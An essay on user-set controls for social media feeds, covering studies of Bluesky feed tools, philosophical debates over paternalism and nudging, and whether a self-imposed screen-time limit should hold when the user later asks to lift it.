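*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a system for Bluesky that lets people react to posts and then see what the software inferred from their reactions. In an early version, users could click an author or a keyword in a post and turn it into a filter, which includes or excludes matching posts, or a weight, which moves them up or down. A fixed formula then combined the weights with how recent each post was, so users could see how every post got its score.

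Seven people tried this version in sessions of about an hour. They used filters when they were certain and weights when they weren't. One person avoided filters for fear of missing something. People usually added exclusion filters just after seeing something they disliked. Some could describe what they wanted in a sentence but couldn't find a keyword for it.

The researchers therefore added language models, but only to identify topics and turn users' requests into draft rules, which users can accept or reject. The models don't score posts. Users can see a list of all their recorded preferences, read why each post appeared, and undo earlier changes.

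Ten people then compared three versions. The simplest had only buttons for reacting to posts. The middle one added filters, written requests and the list of preferences, and the fullest added topic labels, weights, explanations and the history. All three used the same ranking method and sources.

The simplest version was not always the easiest to use. Its buttons, like a "not interested" button, didn't let people give a reason, and seven participants found that the system had misjudged why they reacted to something. Several felt that a version with fewer controls took more effort. They tended to trust the system when they could see it following their instructions and could fix its mistakes. When people had every control, they reacted to posts as they read and opened the list later to check and correct it.

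Rules that users add in quick reaction to posts can build up into what Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt", which someone later has to clean up. Ruth might ask to see less of an angry botanist in April, less about peat in May and less about planning disputes in June. Each rule would make sense at the time, but together they could hide the news that campaigners have saved her local bog. She can find and delete the rules responsible, which she couldn't do on YouTube after pressing "not interested" forty times. But she has to notice the problem first, and most people don't open social media to tidy a list of rules.

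Seventeen people across two studies are too few to estimate how many users would make the effort. But the comparison suggests that platforms should judge a control by how easily people can correct it, as well as by how much it lets them express.

### Questions before the feed, and a record afterward

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus on wishes that people can't put into words. They argue that people leave gaps in their instructions because they don't foresee the awkward cases. Someone who asks for lighthearted humor may not have thought about how much sarcasm she will tolerate. Ruth, who wants no quarrels, may not have considered whether a friend's complaint about her landlord counts as a quarrel.

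In their system, a language model interviews the user about what the feed is for, which topics it should cover, and what makes a post welcome or unwelcome. It offers examples and raises cases the user hasn't mentioned. The system turns the answers into a written description, then uses it to select and rank Bluesky posts.

The researchers tested this with 400 people, who each wrote a description of the feed they wanted. Participants were then randomly assigned either to have the interview or to revise their descriptions alone, using instructions like the interviewer's. Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first one, and 23% were neutral. Among people who revised alone, preferences were split almost evenly. The interviewer's questions apparently made the difference, rather than the extra time or written advice.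 The researchers found no significant increase in mental effort or frustration.

The interview helped most when people's first descriptions left out their more specific tastes. But nearly three in ten preferred their original description, so a system like this should let people keep it.

Goyal and colleagues describe another system, COMPASS, which asks people for brief reflections during ordinary browsing to help them express preferences that change over time. Ruth, for example, might not know what she thinks of posts about planning disputes until she has seen several.

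Other proposals let people give a feed instructions at any time. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) suggest that direct instructions in plain language would help feeds follow people's conscious goals instead of only their habits. Such instructions would be more useful in a dated log that users could amend. If Ruth asked in March for less election news, she could find the request in October and delete it, whereas if the system had absorbed it into a hidden profile, she would have to remember having made it.

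PILOT's list and history already work much like such a log. Goyal and colleagues argue that if software agents choose more of the posts people see, the agents' memory of what users want should be open to inspection and editing, and the ranking should follow it. Users will find that last condition the hardest to check, because a platform could show Ruth an accurate list of her wishes and still let viewing time decide most of what she sees.

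### When a suggestion becomes the wish

Systems that help people say what they want can also influence what they say. Popowski and colleagues compare their interviewer to a librarian who asks questions because a visitor's first request is often incomplete. A librarian who asks a visitor whether she wants a history of gardening or advice about slugs helps her clarify her request. But if she arrived only vaguely curious about plants and left with books on slugs, it's less clear that the librarian uncovered a wish she already had.

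The options on offer can also influence what users ask for. Kim and colleagues warn that sliders for qualities such as trustworthiness could push users toward the values of whoever designed the sliders. Language models let people go beyond a fixed list, but the model still determines which examples they see. If the software has already ticked "fewer political arguments" and a user only has to press "accept", the suggestion also acts as a default.

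Randomly varying a system's suggestions can help show whether it is detecting what users already want or influencing what they choose. Suppose it proposes "fewer political arguments" to half of its users and "more lively debate" to the other half, and 80% of each half accept. If the halves are alike, at least 60% of users would have accepted either proposal, because at most 20% would have refused each one. For most users, the suggestion would have decided the outcome. If 80% accepted the first proposal and only 10% accepted the second, acceptance would be much better evidence of what users wanted.

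The 400-person study leaves this question open because it compared an interview with no interview, rather than one set of suggestions with another. Its design does include a useful safeguard, since participants wrote down what they wanted before the software suggested anything and could compare the result with their own words. A system could also show Ruth two opposing suggestions side by side, with neither preselected and a blank space for a third answer.

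## Does letting users set the rules avoid paternalism?

Letting users set the rules mostly avoids paternalism. Paternalism is interference without consent, and Ruth consents to a rule when she sets it for herself. But somebody else decides which rules she can set and what happens if she sets none, and either decision can be paternalistic. A platform can also avoid paternalism without helping people, as when it shows Ruth quarrels until one in the morning to sell advertising.

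### Three conditions and four cases

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. It interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, it is done without her consent, and it is done only because the actor believes it will improve her welfare or promote her interests or values. A person who never objects may still not have consented, since she may not know what is happening.

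| Case | Does it interfere? | Has Ruth consented? | Is it for her own good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking secretly tuned to what she would want on reflection | Arguably | No | Yes, perhaps mixed with profit |
| The same ranking, with notice and an opt-out | Slightly | Unclear if she ignores the notice | Yes, perhaps mixed with profit |
| A limit she sets | Yes, while it runs | Yes | Yes, as she sees it |
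| A limit switched on for her | Slightly if soft, clearly if hard | No | Yes, perhaps mixed with public relations |

The secret ranking is hard to classify because Ruth can still search for quarrels if she wants them. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, so the answer depends partly on whether Ruth has a right to know how her feed works. The Digital Services Act gives her that right in the European Union. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which includes interfering with someone's decision-making as well as limiting her liberty, and the secret ranking fits that more easily. Dworkin's account also requires the company to act only for Ruth's sake, so the ranking might not count as paternalism if the company expects satisfied users to stay longer. Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strict.

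Telling users about an influence helps, depending on what the notice discloses. Students in a cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level without realizing that someone put it there to change what they eat. A health warning on a cigarette packet makes its purpose obvious. A platform could be just as open by telling users, "We show you fewer arguments because we predict you would rather not see them. Turn this off here." This notice might not make the ranking less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work. He also describes a useful test, under which a hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew about it and it would then stop working. If Ruth reads the notice and leaves the ranking on, the ranking passes this test.

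Her own thirty-minute limit interferes more than either ranking, since it closes the app, but she asked for it. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, call such arrangements self-paternalistic and point out that they restrict nobody else's liberty. (Whether her consent still counts at midnight, when she wants the limit gone, is a separate problem.)

A hard limit that someone else switches on is the clearest case of paternalism in the table. A soft limit can be much milder. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him go if he does. A prompt that appears after an hour, and lets Ruth continue if she confirms that she means to, works the same way.

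### The argument for letting users decide

The case for user-set controls can be written as an argument:

1. Interfering with an adult's choices without her consent, for her own good, needs a special justification. Helping her with her consent does not.
2. A platform that acts on its own estimate of what a user would want on reflection is trying to do her good without having asked her.
3. The estimate may be wrong about her, and neither she nor the platform can easily tell.
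4. A user who sets a rule, roughly understands what it does and can change it has consented to its effects. The platform doesn't need a theory of what is good for her.
5. Therefore, where controls work about as well as inference, platforms should let users set the rules.

The conclusion is conditional, so the argument doesn't settle what the platform should do if only 2% of users find a "fewer quarrels" setting and a model could help most of the rest.

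A defender of inference can also say that it involves only a weak kind of paternalism. Dworkin explains that weak paternalists interfere only with the means people choose, and only when those means would defeat people's own ends. They would make someone wear a seat belt if she really prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would put a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in his hair. The platform can claim to serve Ruth's own ends, which are sleep and gardens. That defense assumes that she has settled ends for the platform to find.

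### Is there a rational Ruth underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize this assumption as it appears in economics. When people's choices contradict one another, many behavioral economists treat some as mistakes and try to work out what each person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. A platform that estimates what Ruth would watch if she were never tired or tempted does much the same thing.

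A contradiction doesn't reveal which choice was the mistake. In one experiment they describe, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. There seems to be no good reason for such a big difference, and no obvious way to tell which price is wrong. In another study, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon than after lunch. Ruth might similarly ask for a week of gardens after breakfast and a week of celebrity gossip after a long shift. A platform couldn't tell from the two requests which one reflected what she really wanted.

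Even someone who reasoned perfectly might choose differently when the options are rearranged. Infante and colleagues imagine a character called SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as an ordinary man named Joe but also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. He still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a uniquely correct formula for this exists. If reasoning leaves the question open, he can follow his inclination toward whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning.

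Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioral economists, although they emphasize human error, still model people as "faulty Econs", perfectly rational inner agents whose psychology keeps them from acting rationally. If no such inner agent exists, a platform can't justify overriding Ruth's choices by claiming to follow that agent's preferences.

The critics acknowledge some of their argument's limits. They accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. A feed that hides scams or posts Ruth has already seen is probably correcting mistakes of this kind. They also allow that a model with two competing systems may reasonably describe drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Ruth, who makes the same plan every Sunday and regrets breaking it every morning, seems closer to those drug users than to Joe. *The econ within or the econ above* argues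 that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, roughly coherence among a person's attitudes.

The critique also applies less to a model trained on surveys. Such a model predicts how Ruth would answer a particular question, and the platform can check the prediction by asking her. But the platform would be wrong to treat the prediction as a discovery of what she really wants. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, which they call regularization. An adviser who has to act on messy choices fits them to a simple model, without claiming that the person already had the preferences in the model. A platform could honestly describe its ranking this way, but it would then have no grounds for trusting the model over Ruth when she disagrees with it.

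Ruth's settings may also depend on her mood. But a control has authority because it records a decision she made, so it doesn't have to uncover her true preferences. Infante and colleagues note that people who know their choices vary with context might still want those who act for them to respect those choices. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which develops the critique into an impossibility result, describes a similar division among economists. Some, like a platform that infers what users want, work out what should count by assuming that a person's preferences ought not to depend on context. Others rely on consumer sovereignty, which is closer to the idea behind a control.

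The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman question the standard of welfare itself. Reijula and Hertwig cite Rizzo and Whitman's 2015 article for the observation that people often defend nudges as protecting the long-term self from harm by the impulsive short-term self. This defense treats late-night scrolling like pollution, which harms someone other than the polluter. But the long-term self can also harm the short-term self, since the plan Ruth makes on Sunday takes away something she is enjoying on Wednesday night.

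Reijula and Hertwig doubt that long-term wishes are always a person's truest ones, and point out that misers have plenty of self-control. In one of their examples, a man loves sweets, knows they will make him gain weight, and thinks they are worth it. An observer might think he lacks willpower, even though his choice fits both his short-term and long-term preferences. A platform could easily make the same mistake about someone who scrolls for two hours.

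### Someone has to arrange the feed

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that nobody can avoid influencing choices. They call their position libertarian paternalism and recommend nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that predictably alter behavior without forbidding anything or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives.

Thaler and Sunstein use the example of a cafeteria director who has to put the food somewhere, knowing that customers tend to take what they see first. If customers' choices depend on the display, there may be nothing they would choose on their own, which is what an opponent of paternalism might tell her to give them. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she may as well arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". A feed likewise has to put something at the top, and even newest-first order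 favors whoever posts most often.

They are right that no arrangement is neutral, but an arrangement doesn't become paternalistic just because somebody chose it. A director who puts the cake in front because it sells isn't acting for her customers' good. Dworkin also thinks "benevolence" would describe nudges about as well as "paternalism", since many, such as warning labels, don't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy.

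Infante and colleagues find a deeper problem with Thaler and Sunstein's advice that the director follow customers' own judgment. Thaler and Sunstein start from the claim that customers' preferences depend on the arrangement, so their advice only helps her if customers' judgment doesn't depend on it too.

The cafeteria is also a poor comparison for a personalized feed. A cafeteria director has one counter for hundreds of people, so she can't rearrange it for each of them. A platform already arranges a separate feed for every user, so it could ask each of them how they want it arranged.

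### The designer writes the menu

Asking users what they want usually means offering a list of answers, and whoever writes the list has some influence over what they ask for. Kim and colleagues describe Gobo, a system that lets people filter their feeds by qualities such as seriousness and rudeness. Somebody had to decide to include a setting for rudeness and what would count as rude. If Ruth chose to see less rudeness, she might lose her sister's affectionate insults along with the strangers' sneers. Kim and colleagues note that fixed categories make it easier to compare users, but may not match how people would describe what matters to them.

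The best reply is that a short menu isn't paternalistic in itself. A restaurant isn't paternalistic just because it doesn't serve soup, but it would be if the owner kept soup off the menu because he thought customers would order too much of it. YouTube's echo-chamber argument against filtering out whole topics comes close to this. If YouTube is worried about the viewer's own narrow outlook, it is limiting her options for her own good. Concern about public debate wouldn't be a paternalistic reason, though users may still dislike the result.

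Platforms can reduce the designer's influence by letting people write requests in their own words and letting outsiders add feeds, as Bluesky does. Some influence remains because software still has to interpret the requests. The objection is therefore a reason to give users more options, not to go back to guessing what they want, since guessing leaves the designer with even more influence.

### Something has to happen before anyone chooses

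Because most people keep the setting they start with, whoever picks the default decides for most of them. Letting people opt out only partly solves this problem. Reijula and Hertwig cite Riccardo Rebonato, a critic of nudging, who argues that people may be able to reverse a choice in principle but not in practice. Their example is organ donation in Hungary, where the law presumed that 99.97% of people were donors because they had not registered an objection. Perhaps nearly all of them were happy to donate, but with so few objections it is hard to tell how many had agreed and how many had never thought about it.

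Requiring a choice, as the firm with the savings plan did, solves this for a few big questions, such as whether Ruth wants a personalized feed. But nobody would answer a separate question about every kind of prediction that goes into X's ranking. Some people would also rather not choose, and making them decide because deciding is good for them would itself be mildly paternalistic.

A required question can deal with this by offering "decide for me" as an answer. If Ruth reads what that means and picks it, the platform has her consent to infer what she wants, and may serve her very well. So a platform can infer what users want and still let them set the rules, as long as they choose to have it do so.

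Defaults will still govern every setting that a platform doesn't ask users about. The platform could set each default to what most people choose when they have to answer, and publish that as its reason. Users who disagree would still start with a setting they didn't pick, but that is a slight imposition if they can change it in a few seconds and the change lasts.

### Who has time to adjust a feed?

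Using feed controls takes time, skill and self-knowledge, and some people have more of these than others. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which users struggled with the controls and had a limited grasp of how their actions changed what they saw. Suppose Ruth's colleague Ana works nights, reads English slowly and shares a phone with her son. She may dislike quarrels as much as Ruth does but never find the setting that removes them, or not know which of several to change.

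One reply is that this is unfair but not paternalistic, and that platforms can make controls easier to use. In the limits experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where surveys guided people through the setup, those with more signs of addiction benefited more. So the people who most need a control may do well with it if someone offers it to them. Reijula and Hertwig concede that their proposals require motivation and cognitive capacity, but add that a change to one's surroundings can keep working when both are low. Ana, for example, could set a control with help on a quiet Sunday and still benefit from it after a night shift.

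The objection still has some force, because a right to choose does little for Ana if only people like Ruth can exercise it. If a platform can't find a control that Ana will use, a well-tested ranking based on inference, with clear notice and an easy way to opt out, may be better for her. This is consistent with the numbered argument, which favors controls only where they work about as well as inference.

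### The unused button as an excuse

A company can answer complaints about its feed by pointing to a button that hardly anyone pressed. The product then stays the same, and Ruth's bad night looks like her own fault. Reijula and Hertwig describe a similar pattern with obesity, which people tend to blame on individuals even though much research suggests that it has increased mainly because of changes in their environment. This belief may also lead people to underestimate how much a simple change to their surroundings could help. Reijula and Hertwig see little reason to think that people have less self-control than they used to, and think instead that companies have become better at designing environments that overcome it.

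One reply is that offering a control doesn't release a company from its other duties, just as fitting seat belts doesn't excuse a car maker from fixing the brakes. Ralph Hertwig, the psychologist who co-wrote the paper, doesn't want individuals to carry the whole burden either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Ralph Hertwig*, he thinks regulations and incentives should support efforts to build people's skills.

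This reply answers the objection in principle, but a company under pressure may still add a button because that is cheaper than changing the feed. Outsiders can guard against this if they judge a control by how many users see fewer unwanted posts or stop when they meant to, since the number of available settings shows very little about whether they help.

Changing the product for everyone can raise the problem of paternalism again. Dworkin uses the term impure paternalism for a law that restricts one group to protect another, such as a ban on making cigarettes for the sake of smokers who know the risks. A ban on autoplay would be impure paternalism toward adults who understand how it affects their evenings and want it anyway. It's harder to call the ban paternalistic toward someone who turned autoplay off and found it on again the next day, because she never agreed to the change and the law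 would support the choice she had already made.

### Teaching people to arrange their own surroundings

Some behavioral scientists propose a middle position between steering people and leaving them alone. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes nudges from boosts, which try to improve people's competence instead of directly changing what they do. For example, teaching patients to understand medical risks is a boost. They can use the skill to accept or refuse a treatment, and they can ignore the lesson if they don't want it.

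Reijula and Hertwig apply this idea to nudging itself. Experts explain how a nudge works, and people then decide whether to use it on themselves. The model is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks. The goddess Circe warned him of the danger and taught him how to avoid it, and he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Ruth could nudge herself by turning off notifications, switching her screen to gray or leaving her phone in another room. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread could keep it in the fridge, so that it's too hard to spread when they first take it out.

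Reijula and Hertwig suggest teaching these techniques through short fact boxes. Each would describe the problem, the self-nudge, why it works, how to set it up and, where evidence exists, its benefits and side effects. Ruth could learn from a fact box on time limits that a generous limit may feel like permission to keep scrolling, and that she should set hers below her current use. Consumer agencies or charities could publish it, so she wouldn't have to rely on advice from a company that profits from her scrolling.

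A self-nudge also avoids a complaint about many ordinary nudges, that they exploit people's poor reasoning. An opt-out default works because people tend to stick with what they have, and, as Dworkin points out, its success may reinforce that habit. Someone who sets her own default knows her reason for it.

But Ruth can't learn from a self-nudge what she ought to want. Reijula and Hertwig admit that it isn't obvious how their approach would solve this problem, and that an enthusiastic self-nudger could end up with a rigid, joyless life. They agree with the economist Thomas Schelling that too little self-control is a more common problem than too much. Success might also lead people to indulge themselves elsewhere. Ruth, for example, might reward an evening off Instagram with three hours of television. Reijula and Hertwig present most of their examples as illustrations that nobody has yet tested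 as self-nudges. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) have since called for a broader shift toward this kind of approach.

Platforms should explain a control when they offer it. A timer preset to sixty minutes is a nudge, whereas a blank timer that shows users how long they have been scrolling and explains why people override their limits is much closer to a self-nudge. The blank timer also takes more effort to use, so platforms would have to keep the explanation short.

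### Children are a different case

Dworkin's earlier essay *Paternalism* opens with Mill's claim that nobody may tell another person "of ripe years" how to live for his own benefit. Mill did not extend this protection to children. He put the burden of proof on those who want to interfere with adults of sound mind, but with children, as Dworkin explains, he put it on those who object to interference. The numbered argument is about adults, and its first premise doesn't carry over to a ten-year-old.

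Limiting a child's choices doesn't require purifying the child's preferences, either. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child enjoys chocolate and isn't mistaken about wanting it, but the parent overrules her because a balanced diet is good for her. A law that stops an eleven-year-old from scrolling at two in the morning can be justified in the same way, without claiming that the child would secretly prefer to sleep.

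The reversed burden of proof doesn't settle who should interfere. Parents usually know their own child and have no financial interest in her screen time. A company knows only her data and earns money from her attention, so it can't simply claim a parent's authority. Reversing the burden of proof also doesn't make a limit effective. TikTok's 60-minute prompt was easy to justify for teenagers, but it reduced their use by about a minute and a half a day.

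The case for interfering also weakens as children grow up. A seventeen-year-old will soon have to manage without the limit, and some critics of nudging argue that people learn by making their own mistakes. A platform could start younger children with limits that only a parent can lift, then let older teenagers set their own while a parent can still see how it is going. A sixteen-year-old who sets too generous a limit and is tired at school for a week may learn something she would not have learned from a locked app.

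If age-check software mistakes a 20-year-old for a teenager and blocks her feed at midnight, it imposes a hard limit on an adult who never agreed to it. Ruth would gladly agree to the block, but she can't have it because Meta reserves its strictest settings for minors. Letting adults opt in would not be paternalistic, since they would be asking for the limit themselves.

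## Whose wish should win when a user wants to undo her own limit?

A limit that a user set in advance should usually stand on the night she asks to undo it. It should be lifted at once in an emergency, and otherwise the next day if she still wants it gone. Philosophers and economists who have written about self-binding disagree about why the limit should stand, and some of their arguments favor letting her undo it that night.

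Suppose that at breakfast Ruth tells Instagram to close at 11:30 that night. At midnight she asks to lift the limit. Both are explicit instructions from the same adult about the same night, so the platform can't settle the conflict just by doing what the user says. If it always followed the latest instruction, no limit would ever hold, and Ruth asked for one that would.

Wanting different things at different times isn't a conflict in itself. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes knowing that he will want to watch a late film at his hotel. Normally he would make sure that his room had a television, but sometimes he would ask for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch. Ruth's limit is like asking for the room without a television.

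### Is the midnight wish irrational?

Hume gives a reason to doubt the simplest argument for favoring Ruth's morning wish, which is that she is more rational at breakfast than at midnight. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason only discovers facts and traces causes and effects. Learning that another hour of videos will leave her tired can't move Ruth to do anything unless she already cares about being tired. In his view, a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake about what exists or about what will achieve her aim.

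If Ruth wants more time because she thinks her sister has posted wedding photographs, and her sister hasn't, her wish rests on a mistake. The same is true if she thinks scrolling will help her fall asleep and it won't. Hume expects such wishes to disappear once she learns the truth. But if she knows exactly how tired she will be and wants the videos anyway, she has made no mistake. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

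Hume doesn't favor Ruth's midnight request either. He thinks people confuse calm desires with reason because calm desires produce so little feeling. On this view, Ruth's breakfast plan comes from a calm desire for sleep, and her midnight request from a more violent desire for entertainment. He counts strength of mind, the habit of letting calm desires prevail, as a virtue, and Ruth may well want more of it. But Hume is explaining what motivates people, and he gives no reason for anyone else to enforce her calm desires against her violent ones.

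### Judging the night by the long run

Economists who study present bias often give such a reason. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin write that people grab immediate rewards in a way that their "long-run selves" do not appreciate.

Their long-run self is a person with the same ordinary patience but no present bias, according to Duke University's lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024). In the earlier example, that means dropping Ruth's $\beta$. The limit should then stay on an ordinary night, when scrolling is worth −5, and be lifted on the night her friend's baby arrives, when scrolling is worth +5. The long-run view therefore favors how Ruth judges things at breakfast, even when that means overruling the limit she set then.

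It is less clear why $\beta$ should be the parameter to drop. The formula describes how Ruth values the same evening from two points in time, but it doesn't show that her earlier valuation is correct. The term "long-run self" suggests an impartial judge, but at breakfast Ruth isn't enjoying the videos and may underrate them.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. At breakfast Ruth chooses stopping over scrolling, and at midnight she chooses scrolling over stopping, so neither counts as better. Some people would say her breakfast choice is the best guide because she makes it away from temptation. Others would say she can appreciate the reward of scrolling only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices alone can't settle this.

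Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of a choice as a circumstance of choosing, and accept that people's choices sometimes conflict. Ruth's choices would be consistent if a video she chooses at midnight counted as a different thing from the same video chosen at breakfast. They avoid this move because a video the platform chooses for her would then be a third thing, and the platform could learn nothing about it from either of her choices.

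Even by their standard, a limit so weak that Ruth overrides it every night makes her worse off, because at any time of day she would rather scroll until one without warnings than scroll until one after dismissing five. The standard also lets an analyst set aside a choice for a good reason, such as when the situation confused or manipulated the person. If autoplay had started the next video before Ruth decided anything, that might be a reason to discount her request, but simply wanting the video would not be. Bernheim and Rangel even suggest that further principles for setting choices aside could justify the long-run view.

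Without them, the platform has no answer to which wish should win. An economist can leave two options unranked, but when a user tries to undo her limit at midnight, the app has to either open or stay closed.

### Which Ruth should a helper obey?

Schelling asks what a bystander should do. He begins with an old film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab knows what the burning is for but begs them not to do it. Almost everyone thinks the sailors were right to ignore him.

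Schelling thought so too, until he noticed that he was not the one about to be burned. Ahab's later gratitude doesn't prove much, since by then he has his life and the pain is over. Ruth's gratitude at breakfast has the same weakness, because she has had her sleep and no longer misses the videos. Schelling concludes that he can't weigh Ahab's pain against Ahab's life any better than he could weigh one man's pain against another man's life, so he is taking sides when he decides for the Ahab who wants to live.

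He also doubts that we should look for the authentic self. Both selves may be authentic, and the helper then has to try to be fair to two people with opposite needs. But he thinks that in familiar cases we feel obliged to the earlier self, who asked for our help and whom we will have to answer to tomorrow. If a friend asks you to take his car keys before he starts drinking, you don't give them back when he is drunk. By the same reasoning, a platform that a user asked to close at half past eleven should normally stay closed.

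Letting the earlier decision win gives a large advantage to whichever self acts first. Schelling worries that the wrong self might "get the jump" on the other. If Ruth comes home from a party at one in the morning, cancels all her limits for the next year and regrets it at breakfast, the cancellation would stand because it came first.

Schelling admits that bystanders have their own interests, and a company that sells advertising clearly does, because it earns more whenever Ruth undoes her limit at midnight. It therefore deserves little credit for being willing to respect her latest wish.

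The social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) defends binding oneself as a rational response to a weakness one foresees. Schelling reports Elster's proposal that one self usually plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which cares only about the present episode, and that this difference is a reason to treat the planner as authentic. Ruth at breakfast limits what she can do at midnight, but at midnight she doesn't hide the alarm clock to thwart her morning self. On Elster's test, her midnight request to lift the limit should be refused.

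But a skilled planner can still make a bad plan. Someone with anorexia may control her eating with great foresight, and Schelling uses anorexia as an example of where our usual sympathy for abstinence ends. Elster later narrowed his defense of self-binding. He had treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that people who write constitutions are often binding others. Whether that worry applies to Ruth depends on whether her midnight self counts as someone else.

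In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is the psychological connection between her earlier and later selves, such as memories, intentions and character. These connections can weaken over time, so our distant future selves may have a claim on us rather like that of other people. In one of his examples, a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Years later he does ask. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

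The comparison supports both sides in Ruth's case. If tomorrow's Ruth is like another person, scrolling tonight harms someone else. Some economists reason similarly, and Rasmusen (2012) describes a model of smoking with "internalities", effects on a person's later selves that resemble the effects people have on one another. But the Ruth who set the limit at breakfast has then also restrained someone else, the Ruth of midnight, who never agreed to it. Because Ruth changes very little in fifteen hours, Parfit's comparison has less force against a limit she set this morning than against one she set five years ago, which is a good reason for limits to expire.

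### Three reasons for the same request

Ruth might ask to lift her limit because of temptation, which is exactly what she set it to guard against. It is now midnight and the next video looks good, but nothing else has changed since breakfast.

She might also have new information. Perhaps her friend's baby has come early, or the last train is canceled and she is stuck at a station with nothing else to do. If she had known this at breakfast, she would have set a later limit or none, so keeping the app closed would defeat the purpose of her plan. Schelling's example is a smoker who arranges to pay a penalty if he smokes, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well enjoy smoking.

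Or she may have changed her mind. Over several weeks she has come to think that the hour after midnight is the best part of her day, and she still thinks so on Sunday afternoon. The limit then no longer matches what she wants on reflection.

A helper who can't tell which request to credit has to consider how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be, as Schelling points out. Suppose that a share $s$ of Ruth's requests have reasons she would have accepted at breakfast. Using the long-run numbers from before, wrongly lifting the limit costs her 5, and wrongly keeping it also costs her 5. The platform should then refuse if

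$$5(1-s) > 5s,$$

which means whenever fewer than half of her requests have good reasons. But if the good reason is an emergency and keeping the limit would cost her 100, the platform should refuse only if $s$ is below $5/105$, or about 5%. A limit that could block something urgent therefore needs a way out, even if the great majority of requests are plain temptation. It is better still to leave messages and calls outside the limit, so that fewer emergencies depend on lifting it.

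The platform could ask Ruth for her reason. This might make her stop and think, but she would soon learn which answer opens the app. The platform could also infer her reason from her behavior, but she set the limit to avoid that kind of inference. A company that earns money from her viewing would also have an incentive to conclude that her reasons were good.

A delay can help separate temptation from a settled change of mind without the platform having to know Ruth's motives. Temptation often fades during the wait, while a settled change of mind should last until Sunday. New information is harder to handle, because it may be urgent and the platform can't easily tell it from temptation. Ruth can partly solve this by writing exceptions in advance, such as "not when I'm traveling" or "not if one of these five people posts". The platform then only has to check whether her condition is met, which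 is much easier than judging her state of mind.

A waiting period won't always show whether a user has reconsidered her limit or been worn down. Ruth might loosen hers a little each week, as HabitLab's users did with their obstacles, for either reason. If she still wants the looser limit after a few calm days, the platform should take her word for it, because refusing would mean claiming to know her mind better than she does.

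### Five rules for lifting a limit

The rule for overriding a limit largely determines which of these requests succeed:

| Override rule | Temptation | New information | Settled change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant dismissal | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Short delay | Fails if it fades in time | Succeeds, a little late | Succeeds |
| Changes take effect tomorrow | Fails tonight | Fails tonight unless she wrote an exception | Succeeds after a night |
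| A friend holds the code | Depends on the friend | Succeeds if the friend is awake | Succeeds if the friend is convinced |
| No override | Fails | Fails | Fails until the limit ends |

In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) contrast Apple's easily dismissed Screen Time limits with Freedom, a computer program that can block websites with no override. Freedom holds people to their goals, but people often get frustrated with tools this strict and abandon them. A user can therefore keep to a limit with no override every night for a month and then give up the tool for good.

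Short delays are a familiar safeguard outside technology. Schelling notes that legislatures read a bill more than once and that some laws require a waiting period, so that an impulse can pass before it becomes a decision. A wait of perhaps twenty minutes would annoy Ruth on the night of the baby but wouldn't make her miss the news, though it would do little against a temptation that lasts two hours.

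Having changes take effect the next day, as in the 2020 limits experiment, is stricter about tonight but fairer to the two Ruths, because each can change the rules for every later night but not for the night she is in. This also answers Schelling's worry that the wrong self might act first, if Ruth can reverse a change as easily as she made it.

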